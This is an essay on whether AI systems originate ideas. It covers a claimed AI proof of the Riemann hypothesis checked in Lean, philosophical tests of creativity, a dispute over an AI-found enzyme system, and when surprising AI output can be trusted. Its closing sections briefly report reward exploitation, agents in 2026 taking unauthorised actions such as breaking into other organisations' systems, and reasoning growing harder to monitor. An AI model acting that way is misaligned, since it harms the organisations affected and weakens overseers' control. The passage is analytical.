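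A Lean file contains a statement and a proof of it. Lean turns the proof into elementary steps, and a small part of the program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the axioms and from what the file has already proved. The check is the same wherever the proof came from. A model may produce thousands of flawed arguments on the way to a correct proof, as Hindustan Times points out, and the kernel rejects any that fail, like the checkers in the earlier search programs.

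A proof checked by Lean settles a conjecture only if the formal statement expresses that conjecture correctly, and it is easy to get the statement wrong. For example, the Collatz conjecture is that the sequence from every starting number eventually reaches 1. Suppose someone formalised it as the claim that the sequence from any starting number *n* eventually reaches a number no larger than *n*. This looks similar but is trivially true, because the sequence starts at *n*. Lean would accept a one-line proof, and the conjecture would still be open.

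People had already done some of this work for the Riemann hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes a project that added the theory of the zeta function to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the hypothesis. Such a statement must get small details right. If it didn't exclude the trivial zeros at the negative even numbers, for instance, it would be false.

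Someone still has to check the statement being proved, but this is much easier than checking the proof, because a few experts can read a short statement and the definitions behind it. In April 2025 Logan (2025) posted on a Lean forum what he described as a formalisation of the Riemann hypothesis that compiled fully without "sorry", the word that marks an unfinished step in Lean. He claimed nothing final and invited others to test or break it. Mathematicians continued to treat the hypothesis as open, since code that compiles may prove something other than the result it is named after, or may include the difficult part as an assumption. Hindustan Times reported that no outsider had yet confirmed the statement in Alpöge's file either, but the joint statement of 21 November explicitly does so.

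The kernel may also contain errors. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs. A bug in the kernel could let a false step through. People have written versions of the kernel in several programming languages because separately written programs are unlikely to share a mistake. For Alpöge's proof, the Lean and Mathlib groups used the official kernel, some third-party checkers, and two more, con-leche and con-ron, which have formal proofs that they can never accept an incorrect proof. The groups also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case code in the original files interfered with the checking.

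Errors are still possible despite these precautions. Somebody had to check the proofs about con-leche and con-ron, and several checkers could implement the same mistake about the logic. But this risk seems small compared with the risk that human referees miss a gap in a proof of several hundred pages. Even before the joint statement, Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct. He was mainly cautious about whether a Lean check proves what people want it to prove.

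### Proofs that nobody can read through

Philosophers discussed a similar case in the 1970s. According to the four-colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it by reducing all possible maps to well over a thousand arrangements and using a computer to check them, which took more than 1,000 hours. No person could have repeated all the checking by hand.

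The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the four-colour result as a theorem changes what people mean by a proof. He held that proofs convince mathematicians, can be formalised, and are *surveyable*, meaning that a person can check them from beginning to end. Appel and Haken's proof was convincing, and there was good reason to think that a formal version existed, but nobody could survey it. It relied partly on the observation that a computer had run and printed certain results. Tymoczko concluded that the theorem rested partly on a well-conceived experiment, and that mathematicians knew it as scientists know things, rather than purely by reasoning.

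He illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians. A genius called Simon proves many results in the usual way, then begins to announce others that he says are too long to write down. Because his word has always been reliable, the Martians start to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought that "by computer" has the same logical form as "Simon says". The difference is that people have good evidence about why computers are reliable.

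Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it is not part of what makes it a proof. On this view, Appel and Haken changed only the method of checking. Long proofs by humans give him some support. The classification of finite simple groups, a result about the basic building blocks of symmetry, takes up well over 10,000 journal pages by many authors. Mathematicians use it even though hardly any could claim to have checked all of it, so they already rely on other people's word.

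By 2005 Georges Gonthier had checked a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in Coq, an older program of the same kind as Lean. This removed much of the worry that Appel and Haken's programs contained mistakes, but the proof is still not surveyable, because people must now trust Coq instead, although it is more general and better tested. The Riemann proof is a more extreme case, since people could at least follow the strategy behind the four-colour proof and knew what the computer was checking. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the Riemann proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but "we just don't know what the proof is".

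### Discovery and justification

The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that many philosophers had overestimated how much the opacity of neural networks matters because they overlooked how scientists use them. He relied on an old distinction between how someone arrives at an idea and what justifies believing it. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and nobody needs to understand the dream if experiments support the idea. Similarly, a network that nobody understands can suggest a hypothesis, which people then test by ordinary means.

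One of Duede's cases comes from knot theory. In 2021 researchers trained a network to predict one property of a knot from a list of others. They found which of these the network relied on most, used this to form a conjecture, and then proved a theorem. The network's opacity did not weaken the theorem, because the proof does not use the network.

By this argument, nobody has to understand Claude to be justified in believing the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean check would be just as good wherever the code came from. But people could read the proof in the knot case, while this one is too long to read, so anyone who accepts it relies on the checkers and on the people who ran them.

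This difference may explain why Duede is less positive about the new proofs. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs matter to mathematicians because they give "non-testimonial reasons" for a belief. In principle, anyone can check a proof without trusting anyone else. They add that until recently a person who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and could pass them on to others. A formal proof can be valid without anyone understanding it. They therefore want mathematicians to reconsider whether formal proof should be their ideal.

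They are right that something is missing, but "empty triumph" goes too far. Many theorems about primes, and some in computing, assume that the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. A correct proof removes that assumption from all of them, whether or not anyone understands the proof. Eugenia Cheng compared the AI proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, which would be a great technological achievement but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. The comparison is fair to mathematicians who care about how a result is reached, but the proof would still be useful to someone who needs to know whether the hypothesis is true.

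The complaint is stronger when it is about what the field loses. Tao wrote after the Navier–Stokes announcement that solving the problem this way had deprived the field of lessons, insights and collaborations that the search would otherwise have produced. Conrad called it "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof that he did not fully understand. Alpöge has said he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. If he had kept it private until then, nobody else could have started explaining it, but mathematicians working on competing approaches might have had time to finish theirs.

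A first proof is often a bad guide to how well people will eventually understand a result. In 1799 Paolo Ruffini published a 500-page argument that no general formula of the usual kind solves equations of the fifth degree. It had a gap, and most mathematicians ignored it. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved the same result in six pages. Tao has argued that mathematicians should give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs, which includes giving a result "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted in McBurnett). Alpöge expects that his own proof can become much simpler. The 76,000-line version suggests that it can be made shorter, but shorter code is not necessarily easier to learn from.

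### Can machine learning produce strong novelty?

Even before these proofs appeared, philosophers of science disagreed about whether machine learning can produce *strongly novel* results, meaning results that change the concepts or theories that scientists work with.

Emanuele Ratti argued in 2020 that machine learning could not produce novelty in molecular biology, at least not in the strongest sense. He distinguished three grades of novelty. A program might suggest another model of a familiar kind, show that a whole family of models needs changing, or change the concepts biologists use to describe what they study. Ratti thought that only the first happens in practice, because people label the training examples with existing concepts, or use those concepts to interpret the groups a program finds by itself. They also rely on existing theory to decide whether an unexpected output is reliable.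 In 2022, Boge was slightly more open to the possibility. He allowed that deep learning could stimulate radical changes in concepts, but thought this unlikely unless people with the right unusual ideas happened to be there to interpret the results.

Champion, in *Strong Novelty Regained*, replies that a program built with old concepts can still lead to new ones. Her example is a network that predicts where an earthquake's aftershocks will occur. Its training data are labeled by whether each place had an aftershock, which is an old and simple concept, but these labels do not settle the interesting theoretical question of how aftershocks are related to the main shock. Champion also objects that Ratti and Boge concentrate on conceptual change, although a result can matter to science in other ways, such as by surprising researchers enough to send them in a new direction. She also thinks that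 the people and the machine should often be assessed together.

Mathematics supports her first point. People state every conjecture in concepts they already have, but a proof can still provide strong novelty. Évariste Galois took up the old problem of solving equations soon after Abel and answered it with the idea of a group, now a central concept in mathematics. A Lean file can also introduce definitions that nobody has used before, so the format doesn't limit a machine to familiar concepts.

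Boge's condition is harder to dismiss. A new definition in Alpöge's code would change mathematics only after someone had noticed it and seen what else it could be used for. The October proof had suitable readers within two weeks, including two of the people whose techniques it used. They could recognise what was surprising about how it combined known ideas. If Claude's proof contains an idea that belongs to no existing technique, no reader will have that advantage.

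## Whether the originality belongs to the machine

If readers of the Riemann proof find a new idea in it, they will still have to decide who originated the idea. It could be Alpöge, Claude, the people who built Claude, the mathematicians whose work Claude learned from, or nobody. Some researchers have looked for a test that would settle such cases. Others have asked what something must be like to originate anything.

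### The Lovelace Test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001) proposed the Lovelace Test as a better test than Turing's imitation game. They complained that the imitation game encourages programmers to trick the judges, and that the programmers know this is all they have done. The Lovelace Test depends instead on what a system's designer can explain.

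Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, gives the exact conditions. A system passes if and only if:

- it produces some output;
- the output comes from processes that the system can repeat, and not from a chance hardware error;
- the designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the system produced it.

The second condition excludes lucky accidents. *The Lovelace Test Responds*, a blog post, quotes the example of a robot that helps to assemble a Toyota Camry and attaches a spare tyre to the bumper by mistake. Some designers see this as the first step towards a new kind of car, but nobody would credit the robot with originating the car. If a bug caused the mistake, the robot could repeat it, but it would still fail the third condition because the programmers could find the bug.

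That condition also excludes Turing's surprise about the voltage, because he could explain it afterwards. In *The Lovelace Test vs. the Turing Test*, Marks accepts that programs often surprise their programmers. He asks whether the programmer still cannot explain the result in hindsight.

The test's difficulty depends on what counts as an explanation. DeepMind's engineers can explain in general terms how AlphaGo found move 37, because they wrote the search and trained the networks. If a general explanation is enough, the designers of any system can explain everything it does, and no system will ever pass. Riedl reports a similar criticism, that anyone with the resources to build a system could explain its output given enough time, and could even work out what data a learning system needed to produce it. As with Abramson's condition, much depends on how much time one allows.

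If an explanation must instead show why the network valued this particular move so highly, the test becomes too easy to pass. Anthropic's researchers could not satisfactorily trace how Claude answered most of the prompts they tried. By this standard, Claude could pass with a dull answer to one of those prompts, because none of the three conditions requires the output to be new or good.

The test also makes originality depend on the state of research. Suppose a program composes a fine piece of music, and ten years later better tools let its designer trace how it did so. The program would pass at first and fail later, though neither it nor the music had changed. This is hard to accept, because Mozart would still have written his melodies even if a neuroscientist explained exactly how his brain produced them.

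A defender of the test could reply that nobody will ever explain a human mind in this way. Bringsjord co-wrote a book defending the idea that some human thinking is not computable, and Marks wrote one called *Non-Computable You*. People who believe this can accept that every program fails the test. But their belief is a separate reason to deny that programs originate anything, and the test doesn't support it.

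The test has a more modest use as evidence. If the designers cannot explain a result, the case for crediting them is weaker, as it is when they did not foresee the result. The case for crediting the machine is no stronger, because the network may have copied the result from its training data in a way nobody can trace. Only a better explanation would reveal this.

### Making things to order

In Riedl's own test, Lovelace 2.0, an evaluator chooses a type of work, such as a story, and sets any constraints that people can put into words. In Riedl's example, a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The system passes if the evaluator is satisfied that the result is the chosen type of work and meets the constraints, even if it baffles no one. A referee can veto requests that would be unrealistic for an average person.

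The constraints make it difficult to pass by copying. If one existing story in ten happened to meet each constraint, and the constraints were independent, only one in 100 million would meet eight of them. They also allow researchers to compare systems. Each evaluator sets one constraint in the first round, two in the second and so on until the system fails, and Riedl averages the rounds in which it failed. A system that fails three evaluators in rounds 4, 6 and 8 scores 6. (Riedl calls this the mean number of challenges passed, which would strictly be 5.)

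Riedl gives up a good deal to make the test practical. The work does not have to be beautiful, or better than an unskilled person could produce. The test has no passing score, so researchers can use it only to compare systems. In 2014, Riedl wrote that no story generator could pass. Readers rated stories by models from 2025 about as highly as those by amateurs, so these models would probably do much better.

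The evaluator thought of the aliens and the talking cat, which are part of what makes the story unusual, so even a high score would not establish who originated the story.

Stavrovsky (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Creativity*, objects that both tests are behaviourist and therefore cannot prove that a machine thinks. This is a fair description of Riedl's test. The original test is not purely behaviourist, because two machines that behave identically can get different results if only one of the designers understands her machine. But a designer's understanding of her machine is not evidence of whether it thinks.

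The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* doubts that origination is rare, arguing that people originate something in nearly every conversation because they produce new sentences that suit the occasion. It leaves open whether a computer could do this. Chatbots now do it constantly, so they originate things in this sense. But the standard is low, and someone who asks whether Claude originated a proof wants to know more than whether its sentences were new and appropriate.

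### Delacroix's three perspectives

Delacroix approaches originality from three perspectives. In a *third-person* account, such as Turing's in 1951, an outside observer judges an output by whether anyone could have anticipated it. Delacroix objects that an attentive mother may be unable to anticipate what her toddler will do, but this does not make the toddler original.

In a *first-person* account, Delacroix asks why people try to be original. Everyone grows up with beliefs and conventions they did not choose. Delacroix argues that people need originality to challenge and enrich these conventions, and that it is probably part of how they form an identity, particularly as teenagers.

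A *second-person* account of originality also considers the audience. Delacroix takes this idea from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who wrote that artists depend for their originality on making themselves understood by people who are not artists. An originator has to know what other people expect and break some of those expectations while remaining intelligible. Delacroix thinks machines may already be able to produce novelty, but in 2021 she thought only people could do the interpreting.

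Delacroix also distinguishes kinds of autonomy. A pupil who has mastered long division has *operational* autonomy, and so does a chess program. *Creative* autonomy is the ability to question and change the rules. *Hermeneutic* autonomy is the ability to interpret a society's shared expectations and rework them. She thinks third-person accounts sometimes require a fourth, "fantastic" kind, the ability to create from nothing, which people do not have either.

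Delacroix's classification of surprises uses two distinctions. A surprise is trivial if it only corrects a failed prediction, and non-trivial if it makes people revise their understanding. It is *co-produced* if it comes partly from someone's attempt to originate something; otherwise, it depends on the recipient alone. Both distinctions are matters of degree. The illustrative examples on the right of the table are not hers.

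| | Due to the recipient alone | Co-produced |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Turing's wrong assumption about a voltage | A friend's joke with an ending the listener did not guess |
| Non-trivial | Move 37, for the Go experts who revised their ideas about strategy | A novel that changes how a reader understands her family |

Delacroix argues that only non-trivial, co-produced surprises bear on both Lovelace's remark and Turing's question about thinking.

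### Did the Go experts originate something?

In Delacroix's view, AlphaGo's move 37 required only operational autonomy. She calls the move "generative" because it led experts to rethink the game, but she does not consider it original. The experts could have treated it as just another new move, but they saw that it challenged their assumptions. She therefore concludes that the experts, rather than AlphaGo, originated something.

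One of her arguments is that AlphaGo only made available what people were already acquainted with, since the rules had always allowed the move. This cannot be right as it stands, because the same is true of every move Lee Sedol ever played.

Her better argument is that AlphaGo was not trying to originate anything and did not interpret what Go players expected. Its policy network modeled their expectations, but AlphaGo did not use this model to decide which convention was worth breaking or how to make the break intelligible.

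Even so, Delacroix gives the experts too much credit. They originated a new understanding of strategy, but they did not find the move. If an amateur who had never heard of the convention had played the move, people would credit her with finding it and the experts with seeing why it mattered.

Delacroix's requirement that the output have a future applies only to origination, because an *attempt* at originality can be worthwhile even if it fails. An artist whom everyone ignores has attempted originality, even though the work has no future. AlphaGo's move had a considerable future, although nobody had attempted originality in making it.

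### Can a computer be surprised by us?

Delacroix wrote before chatbots became widely used, and her claim about interpretation is now harder to defend. A language model can identify which convention a poem breaks, or rewrite an explanation for a child. These tasks require some grasp of what an audience knows and expects.

She also suggested that something counts as art only if the algorithm behind it can claim to have tried to interpret the world around it. Any chatbot can now make this claim, but the claim is weak evidence that the chatbot tried to do so, because Claude's account of how it added two numbers did not match the method it had used.

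Newer systems give less reason to doubt her first-person point that people need to be original. In the metaphor experiment, most models showed little tendency to move away from river metaphors unless prompted to.

Delacroix ends by reversing Turing's question of whether computers can surprise us. She asks whether we can surprise them, in a non-trivial and co-produced way. In an earlier draft, *Can 'Digital Computers' Be Surprised by Us?* (2017), she suggested that a machine able to interpret well enough to be surprised in this way might eventually originate things too.

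A computing machine can be surprised in a trivial sense, as when a language model gives a low probability to an odd sentence. Researchers have also built learning programs with "artificial curiosity", which look for data that their current models predict badly. Delacroix accepts that such data can change a program's model as well as correct a prediction, but nobody has tried to communicate anything to the program.

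A chatbot comes closer, since it may withdraw an earlier claim when a user gives it an original argument, and then apply that argument to new cases. However, its weights normally stay the same while people use it, so the next user will get the old view unless the company retrains the model or the program saves notes. A reader changed by a novel usually stays changed. The answer to Delacroix's question, at least judging by what chatbots write, is that people can surprise most of them for the length of a conversation.

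Originality also may not require the ability to be surprised. Delacroix connects the two because she thinks both depend on interpreting other people. But a composer might understand her audience well and write original music, even if she has grown too old and experienced for anyone to surprise her.

### Does creativity need an agent?

Delacroix's demand for an attempt is part of a wider view that only agents can be creative. On this view, creative people act for a purpose, understand what they are doing and judge the results. Delacroix quotes the philosopher Berys Gaut, who defines creativity as a kind of *making* that shows flair and produces something original and valuable. Gaut also argues that creativity requires some understanding, so computers cannot be creative if they cannot understand anything.

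The "if" refers to John Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. He concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding. Gaut's argument depends on this conclusion, which many philosophers reject, often replying that the whole system might understand Chinese even if the person inside it does not.

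Other accounts locate creativity in the product, so they do not require an agent. Delacroix cites I. C. Jarvie, who distinguished the creativity of people from that of the works they make. Boden's definition can also apply to a work regardless of how it came about. In psychology, Gobet and Sala hold in *How artificial intelligence can help us understand human creativity* (2019) that recent developments have shown that computers can be highly creative. Natural selection is another example, since it produced wings, which were new and useful, without any agent intending them.

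An account of creative products and an account of creative acts can both be right about the same work. A melody can be creative even if nobody performed a creative act in making it. But origination is about who deserves the credit, and an account of products cannot establish that.

The agency view is more useful if one considers its requirements separately. An image generator does poorly on all of them, since its novelty comes largely from failing to reproduce its training pictures, and nothing in the process judges whether the result has a point. AlphaGo judged positions very well, but DeepMind gave it the goal of winning. A research agent can also plan, test its ideas and reject most of them, though people usually choose the problem. That alone cannot disqualify it, because a company chemist also works on problems that others chose.

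### Insight in AlphaGo

In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) avoids deciding whether machines have minds by using standards that psychologists developed for animals. These psychologists look for *insight*, in which a complete solution appears suddenly, without trial and error. In one experiment, a raven found food hanging from its perch on a long string. After a few pecks, it pulled up a length of string, held it under its foot, reached down for more, and repeated this without a mistake until it had the food.

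Psychologists often attribute insight to the ability to try out actions mentally before acting, and to domain-general understanding, such as knowing that a rigid object can support things, whatever people normally use it for.

Halina argues that AlphaGo had something like the first ability, because it searched through possible continuations before choosing a move. But it lacked the second. In Tibetan Go, a player who occupies all four corner points gets a scoring bonus. Human players can adapt to this rule, but AlphaGo could not, because everything it had learned was about the standard game.

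The comparison with ravens favours AlphaGo in one respect. Psychologists choose problems that the animals are unlikely to have met, to rule out earlier learning, whereas AlphaGo had played many millions of games of Go. Such checks matter because behaviour that looks original may not be. A crow called Betty became famous for bending a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food, but researchers later found that crows of her species make hooked tools in the wild.

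Although Halina denies that AlphaGo had animal-like insight, she thinks there is a compelling case that it was transformationally creative. A conceptual space in Boden's sense is a group's shared way of thinking, and AlphaGo changed how Go players think. Players used to learn that the second line is "the route to defeat", for example, but AlphaGo sometimes played along it repeatedly and did well. Halina suggests that such sayings help people learn but also make alternatives hard to see.

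On this definition, the transformation was not complete until the players changed their minds. Halina's description is therefore closer to Delacroix's than it first appears. Halina and Delacroix both say that AlphaGo's moves led experts to new ideas, but they differ about how much credit AlphaGo deserves.

Language models since then have been much less specialised than AlphaGo, so Halina's second criterion no longer excludes machines so clearly. However, it is very hard to find a problem that is certainly new to them, because they were trained on so much text. Halina and Henry Shevlin have also written a paper urging care with "rich psychological terms" for AI. "Insight" is one such term, and it can suggest more than a test has established.

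### Passing the credit back

Marks writes that the surprises that programs produce "always result from their programming". One might conclude that the credit belongs to the programmers, or to the people whose work the machine learned from.

Turing's reply about the seed planted by teaching applies to the programmers too, since they also had teachers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people are constrained by their biology and genetic inheritance, perhaps just as computers are constrained by their programs. If credit always passes back to whatever made someone able to do a thing, neither pupils nor teachers deserve any.

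A defender of the argument could say that credit for a work belongs to the first agent found by tracing back its causes. The pupil would then keep the credit and the machine would not, but this assumes that the machine is not an agent. Given that assumption, the argument about programming adds nothing to the agency view.

A better approach is to ask how specific each contribution was. By that test, a teacher who dictates an essay deserves more credit for it than one who taught its author to read. AlphaGo's programmers deserve a great deal of credit for AlphaGo, but none of them chose move 37, and they would not have found it by playing Go themselves.

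The same approach works for training data. If a model's poem repeats lines by a particular poet, the poet deserves the credit for those lines. If the poem draws slightly on each of millions of texts, no single author has much of a claim to it, though the model could not have written it without those texts. Most human writers depend on a tradition in a similar way.

This leaves the pupils with their credit, as most people would want. It does not automatically give the machine the rest of the credit for its work, because on the agency view some of that credit may belong to nobody, as with the wings. The approach also requires knowing who contributed what, which can be difficult to find out.

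### Who discovered the enzyme system?

A dispute in September 2026 shows how difficult it is to decide whether originality belongs to the machine. On 23 September, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a system of repeated DNA sequences in microbes that became the basis of a widely used gene-editing method.

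Anthropic's scientists gave Claude agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and told them to look for interesting new ones. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* reports that about 950 agents searched more than 200,000 sequences in 21 hours. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* adds that they picked out 3,500 of the enzymes and then the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern beside the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched the literature, then concluded that the arrangement was new.

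People at Anthropic then confirmed in the laboratory that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. They named the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ARTs. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and no one has shown that it can edit genes.

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They called the enzymes "jumbotrons" but had not published their findings. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprinted a New York Times report, Mestre had shared with Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper on the enzymes, and he worried that Anthropic had used them to train later models.

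Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme. Anthropic claimed only that Claude had recognised the repeats beside the enzyme and what they might mean. Mestre said his group had found the repeats more than a year before.

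The dispute is partly about whether the discovery was new. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he had been talking to Mestre about the enzymes for years and that "many of us know about these systems". If so, Claude's finding was not new in history, even though nobody had published it. It could still have been new to Claude, which would make it what Boden calls P-creative.

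Whether the finding was new to Claude depends on whether Mestre's work had reached Claude. Mestre pointed out that the enzymes are rare, that their RNA genes are hard to distinguish from random sequences, and that Claude had used data from the same 2022 experiment his group had analysed. But similar results are weaker evidence of copying in biology than in poetry. Two groups that search the same databases for unusual enzymes may well find the same ones, because the enzymes are already in the databases. The speed is also less strange than it sounds, since 950 agents working for 21 hours equals more than two years of continuous work by one agent. Mestre himself said that "coincidences happen", and NDTV found no established evidence that Anthropic had used his work.

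If Anthropic's account is right and machines can deserve credit, Claude deserves credit for recognising the pattern independently, though Mestre's group found it first. Anthropic's scientists chose the kind of enzyme, supplied the examples and did the experiments, so the company's claim that its AI had taken the first steps of a discovery "on its own" leaves out their contribution. If Mestre's suspicion is right, much of the credit for Claude's finding belongs to his group as well.

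Mestre said nobody could be sure without looking more closely at what the AI had done. A full explanation would count against Claude under the Lovelace Test, but in this dispute it could count in Claude's favour by showing that the agent had worked out the pattern from the sequences, without guidance from Mestre's drafts. A record of the agents' work might not be enough, because it would not show what earlier training had put into Claude's weights.

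### How a label changes people's judgement

People may also judge a work differently simply because they think a machine made it. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (Gajewska, 2025) summarises several experiments on this. Ragot, Martin and Cojean told people that some paintings were by humans and others by AI. People rated the paintings they believed were by humans higher for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning, though the effects were small. Chamberlain and colleagues also found a bias against computer art, and attributed it mainly to the belief that machines have little capacity for creativity.

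Hong and Curran's results were more mixed. Human paintings scored higher than AI ones for composition, expression and aesthetic value, regardless of who people believed had made them. That belief did affect ratings of whether the artist had developed a personal style. People with a negative attitude to AI art also gave much lower ratings to works they believed were by AI.

Some of these reactions are reasonable. A personal style belongs to an artist, so it makes sense to consider who the artist is. Someone who holds the agency view can reasonably find less meaning in a painting that nobody meant anything by, but that view gives them no reason to find it less beautiful. The label also doesn't change how much a painting differs from earlier ones, so the lower novelty ratings are harder to defend.

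Gajewska asked 46 Polish students of cognitive science or computer science to judge pictures by people and by DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022. The students did no better than chance at telling them apart under some conditions, and rated the AI pictures about as highly as the human ones. The study was small, with only four pictures in the part about aesthetic value. Gajewska also chose the AI pictures for their quality from those OpenAI had posted publicly, so they show DALL-E 2's best work as selected by people.

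Köbis and Mossink tested the effect of human selection with poems by GPT-2, a language model from 2019. In one condition they used poems picked at random from the model's output, and in the other they used poems that people had chosen as the best. Readers could not reliably distinguish the chosen poems from human ones. The people who chose them supplied judgement that the model lacked, though they wrote none of the lines.

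## Whether a system that surprises can be trusted

A reader who is wrong about who wrote a poem loses very little, but someone who acts on a machine's medical advice, or lets it change a bank's software, can lose a great deal if the output is bad. According to one simple argument, originality makes such uses unsafe because people can trust a system only if they can predict what it will do, and nobody can predict original output.

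The claim that nobody can predict original output is too strong, since a composer's friends can sometimes guess how her next piece will go. But people often fail to foresee original work, so the worry remains. The bigger problem is that "predict" has two meanings in the argument: predicting what an output will be, and predicting that it will have some property, such as being correct. People often can't say what an original output will be, but those who rely on a system usually need to know only that its outputs will be good enough for their purpose.

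### Knowing who will win but not how

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge tried to write about a person with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* quotes his account of how the editor John Campbell rejected the story: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers face this problem whenever they imagine minds greater than their own.

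Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as it did by making those moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have worked out all its moves in their heads, but they still knew that its moves would be aimed at winning.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, observed in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) that he could not predict Kasparov's moves any better than a weaker grandmaster's, because in both cases he would guess whatever move looked best to him. Yet he expected Kasparov to win. He compared this to being driven to the airport by a friend in an unfamiliar city. The passenger cannot predict any of the turns but can confidently predict the destination, if the friend wants to get there, plans well and knows the roads.

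A reader of Yudkowsky's post replied that there is nothing strange about this. If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, anyone can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, which depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reply makes the point more useful by showing that people already rely on simple machines in this way.

A thought experiment in *Vingean uncertainty* compares the chess program Deep Blue with RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities an observer gives to Deep Blue's possible moves. Any given move has the same surprisal for the observer whichever program makes it, but the observer should expect Deep Blue to play far better. For example, someone who knows only the rules might give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5 per cent. If two of the 20 were always serious blunders, RandomBlue would get through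 40 moves without a blunder only about 1.5 per cent of the time. Deep Blue would avoid nearly all the blunders, although the observer could not say which moves they were.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. This is plausible, except in games as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves. But the claim covers only specific actions and leaves open how well people can predict results. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that an agent that builds a successor must approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what it will do. Human developers who release a capable model are in much the same position.

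These examples make prediction look easier than it often is, because the observer knows the goal. A passenger whose driver is a kidnapper will probably not reach the airport, and a skilled driver makes reaching it even less likely. Developers don't write a trained network's goals into it directly, and training can produce a network that exploits its score. Passengers also want the driver to reach the airport without running anyone over, and a record of getting people to their flights on time is little evidence that a driver is safe.

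### How much a checker helps

People can also predict that outputs will be good if they test each one and discard the failures, as FunSearch does. How well this works depends on how often the checker passes a bad candidate, and on how many candidates were good to begin with. If a fraction *g* of the candidates are good, and the checker passes every good one and a fraction *f* of the bad ones, then the share of accepted outputs that are bad is

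(1 − *g*) × *f* / [*g* + (1 − *g*) × *f*]

The table shows what happens to a million candidates.

| Share of candidates that are good | Bad candidates the checker passes | Good outputs accepted | Bad outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 95 | about 0.2% |
| 5% | 1 in 10 | 50,000 | 95,000 | about 66% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 100 | about 9% |
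| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 1,000 | 99,900 | about 99% |

If 5 per cent of candidates are good, someone using the strict checker could rely on the accepted outputs for many purposes without having foreseen any of them. But when good candidates are rare, as they tend to be for hard problems, about 9 per cent of the outputs the same checker accepts are bad. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the checker would have to accept only about 1 in every 100,000 bad candidates.

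Combining checkers helps if they make different mistakes. If independent checkers each pass 1 bad candidate in 10, two will both pass 1 in 100, and four will all pass 1 in 10,000. But if all four overlook the same kind of error, they are no better than one at catching it.

The calculation also assumes that the checker's error rate stays the same. A search that keeps whatever scores well may find and produce more of the bad candidates that the checker passes, as AlphaEvolve did with its nearly coincident points. An error rate measured on ordinary bad candidates can then be much too low. Lean is much harder to exploit this way, though people still have to make sure that it has checked the right statement.

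### When there is no good checker

A checker that passes good and bad candidates equally often is useless, because the accepted outputs contain the same share of bad ones as the candidates did. The reviewers of research ideas, who agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, may not have been much better. When the checker is this weak, the quality of the outputs depends mainly on the generator. If 90 per cent of the generator's candidates are good, even a checker that passes 1 bad candidate in 10 leaves only about 1 per cent of the accepted outputs bad.

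People can also treat an unchecked output as a suggestion and test it more slowly, as the researchers did when they spent over 100 hours on each idea. This takes a lot of time, so it makes sense only for a few promising outputs. Alternatively, people can use the machine only where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. For example, a company that asks for 50 slogans loses almost nothing if it dislikes 49 of them.

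Actions are harder to check than proofs or slogans, because an action may do harm before anyone has examined it. In 2026, AI agents from leading companies repeatedly took unauthorised actions, including breaking into other organisations' computer systems. One precaution is to monitor an agent's reasoning and stop it before it acts, but OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

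### Trust and reliance

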